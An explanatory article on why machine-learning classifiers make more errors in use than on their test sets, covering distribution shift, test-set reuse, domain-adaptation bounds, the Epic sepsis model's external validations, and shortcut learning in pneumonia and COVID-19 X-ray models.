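# Why machine-learning models make more errors in use than on their test sets, and whether explanation rules can find those errors

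## What a test score promises

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In machine learning, developers collect examples labelled with the correct category instead of writing the classification rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program, now called a model, until its outputs match most of those labels. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training as a held-out test set. The finished model's test accuracy is the share of these examples it classifies correctly.

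Models often do worse in use than their test scores suggest. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They called their findings preliminary, but consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between how AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) perform on benchmarks and how they perform in deployment. Explaining such a gap requires knowing what a test score measures and when it carries over to new data.

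### The error rate and its estimate

Statisticians treat the cases a model may face as random draws from a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs and how often each label goes with it. Let D be such a distribution. The model's true error rate, E(D), is the probability that its output differs from the correct label on a random draw from D. Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody has D itself, only samples from it. A held-out test set S with n examples supplies an estimate:

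E(S) = (number of examples in S that the model gets wrong) / n

Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

The estimate works for the same reason an opinion poll does. Training has ended before the model sees the test examples, so each example is a separate trial that comes out wrong with probability E(D), and E(S) is the average over n trials. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the standard deviation of this average, which is the square root of E(D) × (1 − E(D)) / n. It is largest when the model is wrong half the time, so it never exceeds √(0.25/n), which is one percentage point for 2,500 examples and half a point for 10,000. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the test score contains the true rate about 95% of the time. With 10,000 examples, that interval extends at most one point either side, or roughly 0.4 points for a model with an error rate of 5%.

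The calculation uses an approximation for large samples. A stricter inequality that holds at any sample size raises the requirement to about 15,000 examples, even for a bound in only one direction. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used an exact method and found the same one-point margin for 10,000 examples. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% widened the margin to no more than two points. Chance alone therefore cannot explain a drop of ten points on a test set of that size.

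An overall error rate does not show which errors a model makes, and for that researchers use two further measures, one class at a time. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are right: of all the X-rays the model labels "pneumonia", how many show pneumonia. Recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds: of all the X-rays that show pneumonia, how many it labels so. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, write both as conditional probabilities for a class α:

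Precision = P(true label is α | model predicts α)

Recall = P(model predicts α | true label is α)

Both depend on the distribution, just as the error rate does, and either can change when the distribution changes.

### Two assumptions behind the interval

The one-point margin holds only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will face, and only if the developers chose the model independently of the test set. If either condition fails, a larger test set does not fix the problem.

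A model is trained and tested on source data, then used on target data. Testing on more source examples narrows the confidence interval around the error rate on the source distribution, but the user needs the rate on the target distribution. A hospital that tests a model on a million X-rays from one scanner learns the model's error rate on that scanner to within a tenth of a percentage point, but has no comparable guarantee for a different scanner. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the kind of generalization that a held-out test measures as doing well on "more data from the same source".

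NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which summarises the agency's guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider population of similar questions, and its confidence interval is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark, and no formula can determine whether a user's questions are similar.

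Independence fails less visibly when a developer tests a model, looks at the score, changes the model and tests again on the same examples. The second model depends on the test set because the first score influenced its design. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that such repeated use can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set, meaning that the model fits those particular examples better than the distribution they came from.

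*Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that if developers fix k models in advance and score them all on n examples, the largest error in any score grows at most in proportion to √(log k / n). If each new model may depend on the earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, these figures are about two and ten percentage points. More test examples reduce both figures, but they do not make the later models independent of the test set, and the usual 95% interval still does not apply to those models' scores. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary tuning may produce much smaller errors.

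One remedy is to score models on data their developers cannot access, so that test items do not end up in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a trade-press report from July 2026, describes a NIST programme that does this. Hiding the data helps keep the test independent of training, but it does not make the test questions more like the ones users will ask.

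### Ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs (covariates) changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A pedestrian has the same label at night, but dark images are now common. Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. On a test set with 5% night images, its error rate is 2.9%. If half the images in use are night images, the rate rises to 11%, even though the error rate for each kind of image is unchanged.

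**Concept shift** means that the same input now has a different label, or a different probability of each label. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A model that learned one region's word for a drink will mislabel the same drink in a region that uses another word.

In **label shift**, the frequencies of the labels change, but the inputs typical of each label stay the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of pneumonia, which is more common in winter than in summer, although an X-ray of an infected lung looks the same in either season. As an invented example, suppose a model finds 90% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. If 200 of 1,000 winter patients have the disease, the model flags 180 of them and 40 healthy people, so its precision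 is 82%. If only 20 of 1,000 summer patients have it, the model flags 18 of them and 49 healthy people, and precision falls to 27%. Recall stays at 90%, and the overall error rate improves slightly, from 6% to 5.1%, so a hospital that tracked only the error rate would not notice the problem.

Real changes may not fit one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found each insufficient on its own for common tasks. It analyses a shift that combines the two, such as when a clinic takes on patients who are both older and more often ill.

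Some assumption about how the data change is still unavoidable. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A model that had always been right would now always be wrong, and nobody could tell from the pictures alone.

### Splitting the difference between two scores

Suppose now that someone collects and labels a second test set, S′, from a new distribution D′, and that the model makes more errors on it. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into three parts. With the signs arranged so that a rise in error is positive, their identity reads:

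E(S′) − E(S) = [E(D) − E(S)] + [E(D′) − E(D)] + [E(S′) − E(D′)]

The first bracket is the **adaptivity gap**, the amount by which the original score was too optimistic because developers had tuned models on the same test set. It also includes the chance error of the original sample. The second is the **distribution gap**, the change in the true error rate caused by the change of distribution. The last bracket, which Recht and colleagues call the "generalization gap", is the sampling error of the new test set. Nobody has tuned anything on the new examples, so this gap comes only from chance, and the one-point margin for 10,000 examples applies.

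Suppose, to invent an example, that a model's original test error is 5%, its true error is 6% on the source distribution and 10% on the target distribution, and its error on the new test set is 10.3%. The rise of 5.3 points consists of an adaptivity gap of 1 point, a distribution gap of 4 and a sampling error of 0.3. In practice, researchers know only the 5% and the 10.3%. With a single model, there is no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues compared many models when they rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set.

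This split leads to three accounts of why models do worse in use. One is that the data changed, so the target data contain more of the cases the model always tended to get wrong, or the labels now mean something else. Another is that the model relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source data but not in the target data. Both accounts concern the distribution gap, and they often describe the same event. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Real patients and healthy men of the same age would not differ in those ways, so the data would change, and the model would fail because it had learned to rely on those differences.

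According to the remaining account, the test score was too high to begin with. One cause is tuning on the test set, which produces the adaptivity gap. Another is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. In either case, a model can make more errors in use than on its test set even if the data in use match the test data exactly.

### When the new data have no labels

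The split requires labels for the new data, which in many uses arrive late or never. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency response, where models that interpret images of a disaster are used in conditions missing from their training data, even if that data came from a similar region. People acting on the outputs cannot wait for someone to label a test set.

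Developers can estimate the error rate statistically from the unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs, or they can use explanation rules, which are readable if-then statements about a model. A *prediction rule* describes when the model gives a certain output, and an *error rule* describes when that output is likely to be wrong. Developers can learn these rules from labelled source data and then apply them to new, unlabelled inputs.

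Shakarian and colleagues illustrate an error rule with a model that labels cars by make and by country of origin. If the model predicts both "toyota" and "us" for the same car, the rule marks "toyota" as an error. The rule's condition is the part that has to be checked on each input, which here is whether the model also predicts "us". Checking it requires only the model's output. Unlike an estimated error rate, the result identifies a particular prediction and includes a reason that a person can dispute.

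A prediction rule offers less direct help. Mohseni and colleagues describe Anchors, a method that explains a model's behaviour with rules of this sort. Such a rule can accurately describe what a model does even when the model is wrong, so it exposes an error only when a reader sees that the condition should not decide the answer. An error rule also indicates that the predictions it flags tend to be wrong, but the evidence for this comes from the source data. The contradiction between "toyota" and "us" is just as easy to spot in photographs from a new country, but finding out how many of the flagged predictions are wrong there would again take labels.

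## The data in use differ from the test data

Source and target data almost inevitably differ, because developers collect source data in particular places and periods, and people use the model elsewhere and later. Accuracy can therefore fall in use even if the developers tuned nothing on the test set and the model relies on sound features.

### Two groups and three accuracy figures

Take a model that classifies 95% of cases in group A correctly and 70% of cases in group B. If 90% of the test set comes from group A, the test accuracy is

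0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

In use, the two groups turn out to be equally common:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The model is no worse on either group than before. The ten-point drop comes from covariate shift, since only the mix of inputs has changed. Now suppose that the labels in group B also come to depend differently on the inputs, perhaps because the hospital that treats these patients adopts a new definition of the disease. Accuracy on group B falls to 60%:

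0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The further five points come from concept shift. Together the two shifts cost 15 points.

How much of the loss each shift accounts for depends on which came first. If the labels in group B had changed first, while B still supplied a tenth of the cases, accuracy would have fallen by one point, to 91.5%. The change of mix would then have lowered it by the other 14 points. The total loss is the same in either order, but dividing it between the shifts requires choosing which mix of inputs to use for the comparison.

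### Why a change usually raises the error

A change in the mix of groups can also raise accuracy. If 99% of the cases in use came from group A, the same model would score 94.75%, above its test result. Yet field reports mostly describe drops, largely because of how developers build models.

Developers keep the version of a model that scores best on source data, so its outputs fit the source relation between inputs and labels about as well as the developers could manage. A change in that relation will make more correct outputs wrong than wrong outputs correct. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model is right on 95 cases out of 100, and the labels of ten random cases flip. On average, 9.5 correct outputs become errors and 0.5 errors become correct, so accuracy falls to 86%. If the model were right only half the time, the gains and losses would cancel out. Random label changes therefore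 reduce an accurate model's accuracy more than a poor one's.

Real changes in the data are not random, and some reduce a model's measured errors. If a hospital introduces a more reliable diagnostic test, its labels will contain fewer mistakes, and a model that had learned the true pattern would agree with them more often.

The argument is weaker for covariate shift. Training to minimise the average error mainly improves accuracy on common inputs, and the training data contain few examples of rare ones. Rare kinds of input therefore tend to have higher error rates, like group B in the example. When the mix of inputs changes, some of these rare kinds become common and the error rises, unless the inputs that become more common are easy, in which case it falls.

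### Inputs that training never covered

Both groups so far appeared in the source data, so a developer could have measured the model's accuracy on each. Suppose a fifth of the cases in use come from a group C with no examples in the training data or the test set. The source data contain no evidence about the error rate on C, so if the model is 77.5% accurate on the remaining cases, its overall accuracy could be anything from 62% to 82%. Only labelled cases from C, or an assumption about how C resembles A and B, would narrow that range.

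*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates inputs that are almost absent from the training data from other causes of lower accuracy. In one example, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may have fallen because Maryland has more people from the demographic groups that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, because people with the same demographics have a different chance of being employed in the two states, or because Maryland has groups that are almost absent from West Virginia.

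The remedy depends on which of these is true. If Maryland has more of the familiar but difficult groups, developers can retrain on the West Virginia data and give those groups more weight. If similar people have a different chance of employment in Maryland, developers need new labels from Maryland, or additional inputs that account for the difference between the states. If groups are missing from the West Virginia data, developers have to survey people in those groups. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between familiar and new inputs can be somewhat arbitrary, since a group that seems new may only be rare in the source data. They also point out that developers can compare how labels depend on inputs only for inputs that occur in both places.

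### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that a model's target error cannot exceed a sum of three terms. In the notation of the previous section, the bound given in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) reads:

E(D′) ≤ E(D) + ½ d(D, D′) + β

It covers problems with two labels and applies to every model in a chosen class, such as all neural networks of a given design. E(D) is the model's source error.

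The second term, half the divergence d, measures how much the input distributions differ. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The term is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. (*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) includes the ½ in its definition of d, so its bound has no ½.) If two models disagree on 3% of source images and 20% of target images, this term is at least 17 percentage points.

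Developers can estimate this term from unlabelled samples because counting disagreements requires no labels, although searching all possible pairs of models may be hard. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the divergence has two advantages over the L1 distance, a general measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is never larger than the L1 distance, and it takes the class of models into account. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees therefore adds nothing to the bound.

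The last term, β, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint model, which is the model in the class with the smallest such sum. β is small if a single model in the class could do well on both distributions, even if the developers have not found it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof, which compares the developers' model, h, with the best joint model, h*:

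1. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source inputs.
3. On a source input, the models can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

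Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½ d, plus the source and target errors of h*, which together make β.

Nobody can calculate β without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, d and the model's source error are both zero, yet its target error is 100%. Any model that labels a picture correctly under the old scheme labels it wrongly under the new one, so β is also 100% and the bound still holds. A developer with only source labels and unlabelled target pictures would choose the same model whether or not someone had swapped the labels, and so could not guarantee a low error in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that making the source and target inputs look more alike cannot make the target error small if the best shared model is bad.

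Even when β is small, the bound can be too loose to predict an error rate. In the two-group example, the source error is 7.5%. If the class contains two models that agree on all of group A and disagree on all of group B, they disagree on 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so the second term is 40 points. The bound is then at least 47.5%, but the change of mix raised the error only to 17.5%. The theorem is more useful as a list of conditions that must hold for a test score to apply in use, one of which cannot be checked from the inputs.

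### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

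In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had supplied none of the data used to develop it. Their retrospective study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations.

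Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random scoring has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

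At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

The interval is too narrow for chance to explain the gap. A pure label shift cannot explain it either, because the AUC measures how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, and that does not change if sepsis merely becomes more or less common. Either the patients differed from those in Epic's data, or the two evaluations differed in whom they counted as septic or in which scores they used.

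There is good evidence that the mix of patients affects how well the model performs. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. However, all nine AUCs (0.54 to 0.72) were below Epic's range, which suggests that something besides the local mix of patients lowered them.

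Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, provide a cleaner comparison, though for the second version of the model. They ran it at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians its scores. Its AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The model, the hospitals and the definition of sepsis were the same both times. The full sample also included many people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are presumably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. A developer who tests on many such visits will report a higher AUC than a hospital that tests only on admitted patients.

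### Other explanations for the drop

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same encounters under three established definitions of sepsis and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A new definition is formally a concept shift, but evaluators can introduce it without any change in the patients.

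The timing of the scores has an even larger effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the original model in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan centre. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. With only the scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62, close to the 2021 result. They then excluded every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can indicate that the clinician already suspects sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance.

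In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the criteria were met, and antibiotics were among the Epic model's inputs. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came after clinicians had recognised the illness. Earlier scores also use less information, so Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its loss came partly from lack of data and partly from reliance on clinicians' behaviour.

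According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low alert threshold. The threshold affects the counts of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Epic's AUC figures and the 2021 result differed by 0.13 to 0.20. In these studies, a different selection of patients changed the AUC by 0.14, a different definition by up to 0.09, and a different choice of scores by as much as 0.40. The first two figures come from the newer version of the model and may not apply exactly to the older one. Even so, differences in how Epic and the 2021 study evaluated the model could have produced much of the gap, so the case is weaker evidence for distribution shift than the size of the gap suggests.

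### The second version and other hospital tools

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients, which brings the source data closer to the target data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the new version's range to 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop in one of their checks, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

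At two of the four health systems, the new version scored higher than in Epic's own tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86. It reached 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Most sepsis cases at these two sites began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than half at the two sites with lower scores. Sepsis that begins outside hospital is probably easier to predict, so Emory and MetroHealth may have had easier cases than those in Epic's tests. However, all four systems had adapted the model to local data, and the study could not show how it would have performed without this.

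Although the AUC was high, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than expected.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) looked beyond sepsis in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They collected 22 studies, with more than 2.3 million patients, that tested Epic's tools outside the company, and pooled the results for each tool with more than one study.

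| Tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, lost almost no performance on average. Even this tool's results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across sites, so the pooled figure would have poorly predicted its performance at some hospitals.

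The end-of-life index lost 0.13, and the studies behind that figure covered very different patients. Among about 216,000 people aged 65 or older, its AUC was 0.82, and the outcome it predicts occurred in 2.7%. In two much smaller groups of cancer patients, its AUC was 0.73 and 0.71, and the outcome occurred in 23% and 29%. When almost everyone in a group is seriously ill, the patients who will die soon are harder to tell apart from those who will not. The difference in how often the outcome occurred would not lower the AUC by itself.

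## The model relied on features that do not carry over

When a hospital buys a new scanner, its X-rays look slightly different, but radiologists can still recognise pneumonia in them. A model that had learned the signs radiologists use would lose little accuracy. On this view, if a model's accuracy does fall, the cause is what the model learned, and the new scanner only exposed the problem.

### Shortcuts

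In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed how a test can miss a shortcut. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A model could therefore identify the object by its shape, position or number of white pixels.

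The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the objects appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to classify by position. No test set from the original source, however large, could have revealed this, because all three rules work on those pictures.

A shortcut can score higher on the test set than the feature the developers intended the model to use. Suppose technicians at one hospital put a marker on X-rays when they suspect pneumonia. A model that uses only the marker is 95% accurate there, and a model that uses only the lungs is 90% accurate. Developers who go by the test score will choose the marker model. At another hospital, where technicians place markers at random, the marker model is right half the time, while the lung model is still 90% accurate.

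Training also tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that, under the most common training objective for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data rarely helps, because a larger sample from the same source usually contains the same regularity. The problem also occurs in animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, until researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

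### Models that score alike and behave differently

The marker model gets a higher test score than the lung model, but the rules for stars and moons get the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developers get.

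One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the number of people each patient infects per day, minus one divided by the number of days a patient stays infectious. If each patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, the growth rate is 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 a day. If each patient infects 0.7 people a day for two days, the growth rate is also 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2 a day. Early case counts therefore fit both descriptions equally well, but at the predicted peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

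D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Their average accuracy was 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy two standard deviations above the average would therefore differ from one two standard deviations below it by about 0.4 points on ordinary images and almost ten points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

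These figures also limit how much of the loss underspecification can explain. The copies lost about 56 points of accuracy on average on pixelated images, and the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points, so most of the loss was common to every copy. However, changing the seed produces only some of the models that could have scored equally well, so the experiment probably understates how much such models can differ.

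A larger model, pretrained on many more images, lost less accuracy. It scored 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, where the standard deviation across training runs was 0.8 points. On low-contrast images, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. Scale raised average accuracy but did not consistently reduce the variation between training runs.

The seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. Each version's scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these differences in similarity and the actual share of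 women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Developers who looked only at the test scores would have had no reason to prefer one version over another.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined a shortcut in medical data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The X-ray reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

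A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia did. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 without using anything shown in the images.

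The network could easily have obtained this information. A separate network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own, so removing the tokens would not have removed the shortcut. Another network made no errors in distinguishing portable scans taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model trained and used at a single hospital could take the same kind of shortcut.

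Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether the difference in rates caused the problem. Every set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new data from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
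| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the source predicted the diagnosis, the higher the internal score. When the sources had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. This is strong evidence that the networks used the source as a shortcut. The evidence that this shortcut made them perform worse in Indiana is weaker. All four unequal training sets led to lower AUCs there than the balanced one, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

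Developers could have noticed the inflated score by testing the original network on each source separately. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, and its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either. Within a single source, the origin of an image cannot help to rank patients, so the separate figures were a better guide to the network's performance at a new hospital than the pooled AUC of 0.931.

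### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced how those groups had assembled their data. It combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients from a public collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore also distinguished positive from negative cases.

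The resulting models did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. Those models also did much worse on outside data. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives came from several hospitals in a different period, so the two groups still differed in more than the disease.

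X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. The researchers then swapped the markers between one COVID-positive image and one negative image. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This is more direct evidence that the model relied on the markers than a drop in accuracy, since nothing about the patients' lungs had changed.

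Concept shift, a change in what the labels mean, was another plausible explanation for the gap. Images chosen for scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, and simpler models did not reduce it either. These checks rule out this difference in the labels, but not every other difference between the patients, such as how severe the visible disease was.

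An external test can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, both at the hospitals that supplied the training data and at new ones. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

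Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to check whether one property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative images. The networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Finding no shortcut in the properties checked does not rule out shortcuts in others, such as patient positioning.

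### Large pretrained models

The networks in both X-ray studies had been pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone does not prevent shortcuts. Whether pretraining helps seems to depend on what the pretraining data contain. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK (2026)* reports an experiment with pictures of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was a shortcut. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, but the same network pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal itself. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had features that distinguished them. It does not contain chest X-rays, which may be why pretraining did not prevent shortcuts in the COVID-19 models.

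Current models learn from far more varied data, but researchers still find shortcuts in them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse (2025)* tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading associations. Even the best models of the time often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples improved the models' results on associations not included in that training, but somewhat lowered their overall performance. One would expect this trade-off if some of the associations are useful in ordinary images, as grass is for recognising cows.

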